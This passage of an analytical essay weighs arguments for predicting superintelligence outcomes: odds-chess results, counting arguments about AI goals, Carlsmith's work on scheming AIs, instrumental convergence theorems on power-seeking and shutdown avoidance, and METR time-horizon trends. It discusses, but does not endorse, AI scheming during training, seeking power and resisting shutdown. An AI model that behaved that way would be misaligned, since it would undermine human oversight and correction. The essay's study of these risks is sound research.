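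*Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that this training made a large difference. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara won six games, lost two and drew two against a version without it that started a knight down. That December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, won one game, lost six and drew seven against the specialised network at the same odds.

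The later results in the table come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Blitz games allow each player a few minutes, and the classical games in Jerusalem allowed an hour and a half or more.

| Engine's handicap | Human opponent | Speed | Games | Engine's share of the points (per cent) |
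|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Navara, March 2024 | mostly blitz | 10 | 30 |
| Knight | Liang, December 2024 | mostly blitz | 14 | 68 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | blitz | 16 | 88 |
| Rook | Nakamura, 2025 | blitz | 14 | 68 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | classical | 31 | 71 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | blitz | 34 | 41 |

The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) notes that Nakamura was number two in the world when he lost 14–2 at knight odds. Xiong's win over the queen-for-knight bot is also less encouraging for humans than it looks, because he has a blitz rating above 2700 and was the only player to beat the bot over a long series. The bot had scored over 86 per cent against strong titled players in the first 300 or so games, which were played at slightly faster speeds.

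The Jerusalem games are the best evidence, because the players had plenty of time and could win prize money. The engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, a player with that rating would score about one point in 2,200 games from an equal start against an engine rated 3500. With an extra rook, these players scored 29 per cent of the points, which is far more but still well short of half. Every human who won played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

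The human's thinking time matters almost as much as the material handicap. At rook odds, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated the bot's strength at 2909 in blitz games against some of the world's top 50 players, but at 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. The bot moves quickly in both kinds of game, so the extra time mostly helps the human. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster some way below the elite, played eight classical games at knight odds. According to a post by Kaufman in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Benjamin led 4–3 before the last game, so he was sure of at least a tie.

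Statistics from casual online games probably overstate the engine's strength. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Gillen (2025) suspects that people who start winning move on to a harder handicap while people who keep losing stay, and that many players make worse moves because they copy the bot's fast play. Neither effect is much of a problem in Jerusalem or in Nakamura's matches.

Experts had expected something quite different. As late as 2020, David Smerdon, another grandmaster, beat the engine Komodo 5–1 at knight odds, according to a report listed in the *'AI chess' directory*. According to Leela Chess Zero, it seemed obvious for decades that a master given rook odds could beat an engine. There must be some handicap that no engine can overcome, since nobody would lose to a king and three pawns. But even people who had studied the game all their lives could not say how large that handicap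 was until the bots had played.

### From the chessboard to the world

During the argument over MIRI's strategy, someone put the Stockfish example to Matthew Barnett. They said that no human can predict the chess engine's moves but anyone can be certain it will win, and asked why he wouldn't accept the same about superintelligence. Barnett answered that the comparison assumed three things he doubted: that there would be two opposed sides, that the AI would want to win, and that its victory would kill everyone.

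The number of sides seems to me the least serious of these problems. A novice playing poker against five professionals can predict that she will lose her money, although they are not a team and she doesn't know which of them will get it. Whether the players' interests conflict is much more important, and Yudkowsky's two examples differ on this point. Kasparov's skill hurts his opponent, while the friend's skill helps the passenger because both of them want her to catch the flight. We can infer the outcome from the agent's skill equally well in both cases, so we cannot use that inference to determine which of them superintelligence would resemble.

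The thermostat example partly addresses Barnett's doubt about whether an AI would want anything. The inference does not require an AI to have desires, only to choose actions by their results and correct for whatever gets in the way. Companies have reason to build such systems because they are useful. But a thermostat does not stop people from unplugging it, and an AI could likewise be very good at its assigned tasks without trying to prevail over humanity. The chess example cannot show how likely that is, because a chess engine makes no choices beyond the board.

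Other critics appeal to chaos. Someone far cleverer than a meteorologist would still find it hard to predict the weather on a particular day next year better than she could. If a struggle for power depended on a few events that were as hard to predict, greater intelligence might help on average but not in that particular struggle.

The best reply is that an agent can often control what it cannot predict. Suppose a player of Heninger's pinball could measure the ball's position after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its course. Even if each bounce multiplied the error by five, the ball would never be more than half a millimetre off. The friend gets to the airport in the same way, by reacting to traffic that nobody could have forecast. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a long plan that cannot be adjusted along the way, but much less of one to an agent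 that has good information and can keep acting on it.

In this analogy, chess pieces correspond to information and the means to act, and humans would start with nearly all of both. They control the power stations, the factories and the armies. The amateur who beat Stockfish argued that an AI caught early might be in a far worse position than an engine without its queen, because being smarter would do little to stop a missile heading for its data centre. Others answered that skill can achieve much more in the world than in chess, because the world has secrets, new technologies and allies who change sides. Unlike the world, some games are so simple that the best strategy is known, and Arbital notes that superhuman play is impossible in them. In noughts and crosses, for instance, a careful child can always force a draw.

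Both arguments are reasonable, and odds chess cannot settle which is stronger. We know roughly what a rook is worth against a master because the bots had played a million games by December 2025, but we have no games from which to learn what an army is worth against a superintelligence. People who were sure about the rook turned out to be wrong, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that human resources would be enough, but not a reason to be sure that they wouldn't be.

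The comparison with chess also overstates humans' chances in one respect. An engine that starts without its queen has to play at once, but an AI that starts at a disadvantage might cooperate for years while people gave it more and more to run.

### The goal

Chess is good evidence that a large gap in skill can make an outcome predictable even when the moves are not, and that greater skill can make up for a serious disadvantage. The other premises are true of chess because people set it up that way. The rules are fixed and complete, one side's win is the other's loss, and programmers gave the engine the goal of winning.

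The last of these matters most. Suppose the city has two airports and the driver reaches the one she is heading for 99 per cent of the time. If the passenger is 60 per cent sure that she is heading for the northern one, the chance that she gets him there is 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59 per cent, ignoring the small chance that she ends up there by mistake. A perfect driver would raise it only to 60 per cent. Once we know that an agent is highly skilled, learning that it is even more skilled barely improves the forecast, and any substantial improvement has to come from better knowledge of its goal.

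We can learn an agent's goal from how it was designed or from how it has behaved. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it, and everyone else could see from its games that it played to win. Arbital points out that when an agent's past actions have had a common result, we can guess that this result is its goal and expect its future actions to lead there too. But a superintelligence has no past actions yet, and engineers who train modern AI systems do not write the systems' goals line by line.

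Bostrom makes the same point more hopefully in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes. He expected superintelligences to arrange the world according to their values, so anyone who could work out those values could predict roughly what the world would look like. He also thought people could influence those values, since people would build the machines.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost anything a superintelligence might want would end in human extinction. They do not claim to know what it would want, and if they are right, a forecaster can predict extinction without knowing this.

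## Does ignorance of an AI's goals support a confident prediction?

Yudkowsky and Soares write, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Both claims can be true, even though someone who cannot predict what an AI will want may seem poorly placed to rule anything out. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a lottery, where nobody knows the winning number but any given ticket will almost certainly lose.

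That prediction rests on a counting argument, which concludes that an outcome is improbable because few of the possible cases produce it. This reasoning works for lotteries because the organisers give every number the same chance. Nobody does this for an AI's possible goals, so treating them as equally likely requires some other justification.

### The argument in four premises

The inference from ignorance to catastrophe needs four premises:

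- Many different goals would make an AI behave well in training.
- Few of those goals include a lasting concern for people.
- Training does not favour those few over the rest.
- A superintelligence with any of the other goals would do people catastrophic harm.

In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the variety of possible goals with an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It may have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks, and most likely it has a mixture of these drives. All of them produce a red barn, but a much more capable AI could satisfy them in ways that have nothing to do with barns.

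Many goals are almost certainly consistent with an AI's training, since any finite set of examples fits many rules. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number doubles, but with 14 if the gaps grow by two. It is also plausible that few of these goals include concern for people, because most things an AI could want have nothing to do with us. The serious disputes are about which goals training favours and whether goals that don't include concern for people would be dangerous.

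### Equal chances of what?

The step from "few of the goals" to "improbable" relies on the principle of indifference, the principle that we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to expect one more than another. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that this gives the right answer for dice only because manufacturers make dice to land on each face equally often.

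In other cases, the answer can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less?

| What we treat as evenly spread | Its range | Cubes with sides up to 1 cm have | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 cm | up to 1 cm | 1/2 |
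| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | up to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | up to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one row to another. She could settle the question by finding out how the machine chooses a size.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies a similar puzzle to AI. If someone draws a chord of a circle at random, the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether they randomly pick the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint. The probability that an AI has a particular kind of goal likewise depends on how the possible goals are divided. Someone who divides them into "cares about people" and "does not" gets 50 per cent for each, while someone with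 the same information who lists them individually gets a tiny probability for caring about people.

In the discussion below that essay, a reader replied that this makes the problem look worse than it is. The answers for the cubes differ only by a factor of four, whereas almost any way of spreading probability over goals makes friendly ones extremely rare, unless somebody deliberately builds friendliness into it. The essay's author answered with an example from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet legs are common among intelligent animals because evolution favoured them.

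Friendly goals are probably a small share of the possible goals on almost any way of counting them. But the example of legs shows that a result can be common even when it is rare among the possibilities. Similarly, in Barnett and colleagues' cookie example, most of the motives one could list are not generous, but people's actual motives usually are.

### Counting and neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers usually train one by gradient descent. They measure how far the network's outputs are from the ones they want, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and change every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. They repeat this until the outputs are good.

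Belrose and Pope tested the counting argument on a question whose answer is known, whether such networks can handle examples that were not in their training. Far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both. By the counting argument, networks should therefore almost always memorise their training examples and learn nothing general.

They work this out for a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trains on 992 problems. A function that gets those 992 right could give any answers to the other 99,999,008, so a random choice among such functions would get only about one in 20,000 of them right. Yet real networks learn to solve new problems, and larger networks usually do so better than smaller ones, even though the larger ones can represent more of the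 functions that get new problems wrong.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. They rewarded networks for failing on new examples, and got ones that were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. So gradient descent is strongly biased towards some of the solutions that fit the training data.

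Several critics replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complicated ones. The same is true of computer programs, where the effect is easier to calculate. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. To memorise 992 answers, the program needs about 14 bits for each, or about 14,000 in total. The chance of getting those bits right is about 1 in 2¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, no matter how many ways the program could answer the remaining problems. If a program that does the addition takes 1,000 bits, its chance is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is far higher.

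Counting programs therefore gives the right answer about addition, and Belrose and Pope have not refuted every possible counting argument. But this version assumes a bias towards simple functions instead of treating all functions as equally likely, and it is not obvious whether simple goals would be good for people. One commenter argued that they would not be, because "pick a goal at random" is a shorter instruction than any accurate description of helpfulness. Belrose doubted that program length has anything to do with the kind of simplicity that networks favour, which she was still trying to characterise.

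### Carlsmith's reply

Belrose and Pope were criticising Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether advanced AIs might scheme, meaning perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at 25 per cent, assuming that companies use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. One of his reasons is that a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming, whereas an AI that performs well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. He prefers a "hazy" version of this argument, which holds only that there seem to be many ways for a schemer to arise, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He did not claim that all goals are equally likely.

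Carlsmith answered Belrose and Pope with a story about a man called Bob. All we know is that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he very probably ate Chinese food. Then we learn that he played golf one afternoon the week before, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about that afternoon, but it isn't clear that we should now think he is unlikely to have eaten Chinese food. In the same way, Carlsmith says, the discovery that networks don't merely memorise does not make scheming unlikely.

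He is right that the failure of a pessimistic argument is not evidence for optimism. But the number of restaurants is more informative than the number of goals. A city has a thousand Chinese restaurants because many of its people eat Chinese food, so the count is evidence about people like Bob. The number of goals someone can imagine has no such connection to the goals that training produces.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Rejecting the counting argument is not enough to justify such a low figure. They would also need good evidence that gradient descent avoids schemers, but they offer only brief suggestions, for example that scheming requires long chains of reasoning that may be hard to implement in a network.

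### What training contributes

The probability the argument depends on is a frequency. Suppose a company trained the same AI a thousand times on the same data, each time from different random starting parameters. In some share of those runs, the AI would end up with a lasting concern for people. That share would depend on the data, the starting parameters and how gradient descent changes them, not on how many possible goals someone can describe.

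Good goals could be very rare before training and still be common after it. Suppose that only one goal in a trillion is good, and that each training example eliminates half of the remaining bad goals and none of the good ones. After 40 examples, about one bad goal is left for each good one, because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. Companies train AI systems on far more than 40 examples. But an example can eliminate a bad goal only if an AI with that goal would behave differently on it from an AI with a good goal. If good and bad goals lead to the same behaviour on every example, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and adding more such examples doesn't help distinguish them.

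A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay described an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that illustrates both possibilities. The researchers trained an AI on a video game in which it had to collect a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of to find the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes, this problem went away. Countless strange rules would still have fitted the data, but the AI learned the intended rule.

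The hardest case is an AI that knows it is being trained. Almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to behave well until people trusted it, so rewarding good behaviour would not eliminate those goals. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* adds that gradient descent may keep replacing such an AI with a more capable agent that has different goals.

Even then, goals that fit the data equally well need not be equally likely. An AI that pretends has to keep track of both the truth and its story, which takes extra computation, and training might favour systems that don't need it. A commenter who defended counting accepted this as evidence against that view, but thought it might be negligible.

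The *AI Goals Forecast*, from the forecasting project AI 2027, reaches a similarly mixed view. The vast majority of possible goals are not on its list of likely candidates, but for most specific goals outside the list, it is hard to explain why an AI would develop them. The forecast also considers proxies, which are goals that merely correlate with high reward in training. These are easier to explain, but the company's intended goals would earn high reward too.

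The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that training is nothing like a random draw. Companies train their systems largely on human writing, and each new system resembles earlier ones that people can study. Gyges compares the counting argument to the creationist claim that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. That claim ignores that evolution modifies existing proteins instead of producing each one all at once. The proteins we use to see red and green, for example, are about 96 per cent similar. The comparison is fair for arguments that rely only on the number of possible minds. But training on human writing does not guarantee good goals, because people write about cruelty and ambition as well as kindness.

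Someone can accept the count and still reach a moderate conclusion. In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one defender of counting suggested odds of 1 to 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ that a random superintelligent network would be friendly. The estimate rose to about 20 per cent for a network that had learned from human text, and to perhaps 50 per cent after further training. The commenter made up these figures as an illustration, but if they were right, predicting whether a network would be friendly would depend nearly entirely on finding out what training does.

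### Evolution as an example of training

Besides their counting argument, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution, the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving many descendants, but most people do not want as many children as possible. Few men were interested when sperm banks offered them the chance to have hundreds. People also enjoy ice cream, which did not exist when their tastes evolved.

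In an informal online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay a dollar to have a million of the next year's babies each carry one of their chromosomes. Almost 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer to having 21,739 children, but a parent passes on only 23 chromosomes to each child, so it would be equivalent to about twice as many. They advise against taking the poll very seriously, because the respondents were not a representative sample and the imaginary offer came from a "shady superbeing".

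Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution and gradient descent work differently. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns during her life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. On their account, evolution is more like designing a training program that then trains a network, so we should expect the result to be hard to predict. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. Someone who grows up where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

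This weakens the analogy with evolution considerably, but being able to change every parameter does not give developers control over every goal. Gradient descent changes parameters to improve behaviour on the training examples, and if two goals lead to the same behaviour there, it may not move the network from one to the other. The example of upbringing also relies on social instincts that human children are born with and a neural network may lack. Other critics prefer a comparison with dog breeding, because breeders can choose animals for the temperament they want. That comparison suggests a more hopeful but more tentative conclusion.

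Evolution selected for reproduction but produced minds that want other things. This single example shows that such a mismatch is possible, but not that a match is vanishingly unlikely. Human desires are also far from random. Most people want some children and love the ones they have, and they enjoy food and sex, which helped their ancestors reproduce. If training worked as well as evolution did, an AI's goals would be related to the intended ones but not the same.

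Yudkowsky and Soares think a partial match between an AI's goals and ours would not save us. Gyges quotes their line "We would not be its favorite things, among all things it could create". An AI that liked people a little might still prefer to replace us with something it liked more. Whether a partial match would be enough depends on how the AI pursues its other goals.

### Why other goals might be dangerous

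Instrumental convergence is the usual reason for doubting that an AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. It is the claim that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom's examples include survival, resources, self-improvement and keeping one's present goals, most of which are forms of power. If nearly every capable agent would seek power, we could predict, without knowing a superintelligence's final goals, that it would come into conflict with humanity.

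This applies only to agents that pursue outcomes. But *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* points out that people are trying to build such agents, because they want systems that can pursue specific results, such as a cure for cancer, over long periods and despite surprises.

Turner and colleagues (2021) proved one version of the claim in *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward, and acts to collect as much reward as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the environment has certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards make it best for the agent to keep more options open. Being shut down usually leaves an agent with fewer options than staying on.

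Suppose an agent can go left, where it is shut down for good, or right, where it can choose between three other final states. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward on the right. So avoiding shutdown is best in three-quarters of the cases. With 99 states on the right, the share would be 99 per cent.

This is a counting argument too. If the modeller described shutdown as three states for the agent to choose between, such as being shut down on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, only half of the arrangements would favour staying on. The theorem is valid, but it does not determine how to divide up real outcomes or which rewards matter to a real AI. It also describes optimal agents, which training may not produce.

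The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), assumed that an agent values each possible world at random and asked what it would then choose. Given any two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. This is compatible with the example above, where each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best, but the agent has to go right to reach three of them.

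Gallow did find some biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or give it more choices later. The first bias arises because a gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes, so it is less likely than the value of a certain outcome to be extremely good or extremely bad. Suppose one option has a certain outcome, two others are coin tosses between separate outcomes, and the values of the outcomes follow a bell curve. The certain option is then the best of the three about 37 per cent of the time, slightly more than the one third expected without a bias.

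Gallow found no bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself, and concluded that the biases he did find support a prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. Those biases can also conflict. For example, seizing power might give an agent more choices but leave a great deal to chance. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would outweigh the other in a particular decision. When critics objected to his use of random desires, he replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked which one they would use instead. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the claim about preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

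Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He also models an agent with random goals, favouring no outcome in advance and ruling out no pattern of values. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that we often cannot say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a master key is at least as useful as the key to one room, whatever its owner's plans, but whether a library key is more useful than a laboratory key depends on those plans.

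Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Such power would be useful for almost any goal, because an agent that had it could bring about almost any outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares have such agents in mind, so this result supports their argument. Tarsney is still unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to train AIs out of seeking power.

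### Useful is not the same as worth any price

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims that often go by the name of instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would seek power. The strongest is that they would seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, but many writers defend only the weakest.

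Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could likewise have some use for power and not want it at humanity's expense. Misaligned goals also don't necessarily make an AI dangerous. For example, there is no reason to think an AI would be dangerous because it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

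The example also shows that the theorems leave out the effect of an agent's other values. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because some of his values count against it, and an AI would need similar values to hold back for the same reason. If concern for people were as rare among trained AIs as it is among possible goals, very few would have such values. The argument about power therefore cannot make up for ignorance about training, because the danger created by the usefulness of power depends on which other values training gives an AI.

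Thorstad hopes that advanced AIs will understand morality well enough to avoid the worst mistakes. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the fear that AIs will take every instruction literally, but it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want, because any superintelligence would know the right answer whatever its goals were.

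### How far ignorance goes

If we knew nothing about how training shapes an AI's goals, it would be reckless to assume that they were good. But we could not call good goals "vanishingly unlikely" either, because that is also a claim about how training shapes goals. Suppose a forecaster considers two possibilities. If training is like a random draw from all the goals consistent with it, a good goal has practically no chance. If training favours the intended goals, a good goal has a 90 per cent chance. If she cannot tell which is true and considers them equally likely, her probability of a good goal is 45 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, she would have to be almost 99 per cent sure that training is like a random draw.

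Confident optimists have the same difficulty. Someone who thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that Carlsmith's 25 per cent is the right probability of scheming must put the overall probability at 0.25 per cent at least. That is more than twice the highest figure Belrose and Pope suggest, although the two estimates do not assume exactly the same conditions.

A credence closer to 0 or 1 has to come from knowledge of training. Researchers can get some of this knowledge by training many small networks from different starting parameters, testing them in situations where different goals lead to different behaviour, and counting how often training produces each goal.

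## How far can observed trends be extended?

Experiments on small networks help predict a superintelligence's behaviour only if their results still hold for much larger systems. Extrapolation, which extends a trend beyond the measured range, assumes that the trend's causes will persist and that the measured quantity will stay related to the one we care about.

A girl who is 100 cm tall at four and grows 6 cm a year will be 148 cm tall at twelve, but she won't be 256 cm tall at thirty, because she will have stopped growing. A trend can also continue after the measure has stopped reflecting what it was meant to measure. If teachers start drilling pupils on old exam papers, marks may rise for years while the pupils understand no more of the subject than before.

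### The time horizon

Many forecasts about AI rely on a trend published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to AI models, and works out the length of task that each model completes half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI works, since AI models usually finish several times faster than people.

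In a review of its methods, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to each model's results, which is equivalent to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. On the same curve, its success rate reached 80 per cent only for tasks of little more than an hour.

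Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, meaning they double in equal periods of time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growing from 12 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes log₂(2000/12), or about 7.4, doublings.

| Doubling time | Years from 12 hours to 2,000 hours | Years from 6 hours to 2,000 hours |
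|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The three rates in days predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier ones less. The corrected doubling times should therefore be slightly longer. The 12-hour figure already includes the correction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the four-month rate for METR's original plot, which METR updated in November 2026.

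The last column is there because the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Without the publicly available tasks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in the human times as well brings it below 6 hours. But starting from 6 hours instead of 12 delays the forecast by only one doubling, or a few months, whereas the choice of doubling time changes it by more than two years.

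The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) likewise found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time was more robust than the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of his analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more, as METR's larger task set shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

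### Will the causes keep working?

METR fits an exponential because that curve matched the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than the alternatives METR tried, and because there has been no sign of a slowdown in its data. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential. On the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate at a horizon of h hours is below the full rate by a fraction h/K, where K is the ceiling in hours. If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, horizons would still be growing at 98.8 per cent of the full rate when they reached 12 hours. METR's estimates are far too noisy to detect that difference, even though no model on that curve would ever reach 2,000 hours.

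Growth might also speed up. An AI that could do anything people can do would have an unlimited horizon, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before such an AI existed. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Horizons would reach 2,000 hours in 1.9 years and become infinite in 3.6 years. If each doubling took 10 per cent longer than the last instead, horizons would reach 2,000 hours in 3.7 years. In an essay on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that a similar assumption in the AI Futures Project's forecasts can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to show which assumption is right.

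There is evidence that the causes of these trends are already changing. METR studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

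Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But if the estimate is roughly right, AI models are now contributing to their own improvement, which they hardly did for most of the period since 2019. The long-run doubling time would then be a poor guide to the next few years.

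Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of bad intentions. *Think Fast*, a project on how much models can do without writing anything out, measured their time horizons under that restriction. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon at about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that these horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The project's median forecast was that they could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

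OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put its time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Only months earlier, researchers had used seven years of data to forecast one doubling a year. At that rate, even 15 minutes should have been more than two years away. The tests were almost too easy for Astra, so the estimate is rough, but even the bottom of its full range, eight minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

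### Does the measure keep its meaning?

Even if the curve continues, a tenfold increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Leading models crossed the easier range between GPT-4, with a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of an hour. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore result from measuring difficulty by how long tasks take people.

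METR has warned that the tasks behind these figures cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. None of those tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, so a forecast of 2,000 hours is nearly seventy times as long as the longest. In its essay, METR also notes that most projects lasting months require collaboration, which none of its tasks do. If someone claims that an AI has a three-year horizon, it is unclear whether the AI could do three years' work alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

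METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of the results, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, but this is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

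AI agents have shorter time horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Drawing METR's curve through these rates at the midpoint of each range gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That would mean a doubling every five months, but two data points for each month are too few to establish a rate. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February.

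In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam estimates that the tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, because METR times people who are new to a task and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast.

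Whether the gap is stable matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is only five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, performance on real work would lag behind the benchmarks by 20 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI can do research on its own.

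### Ability and behaviour

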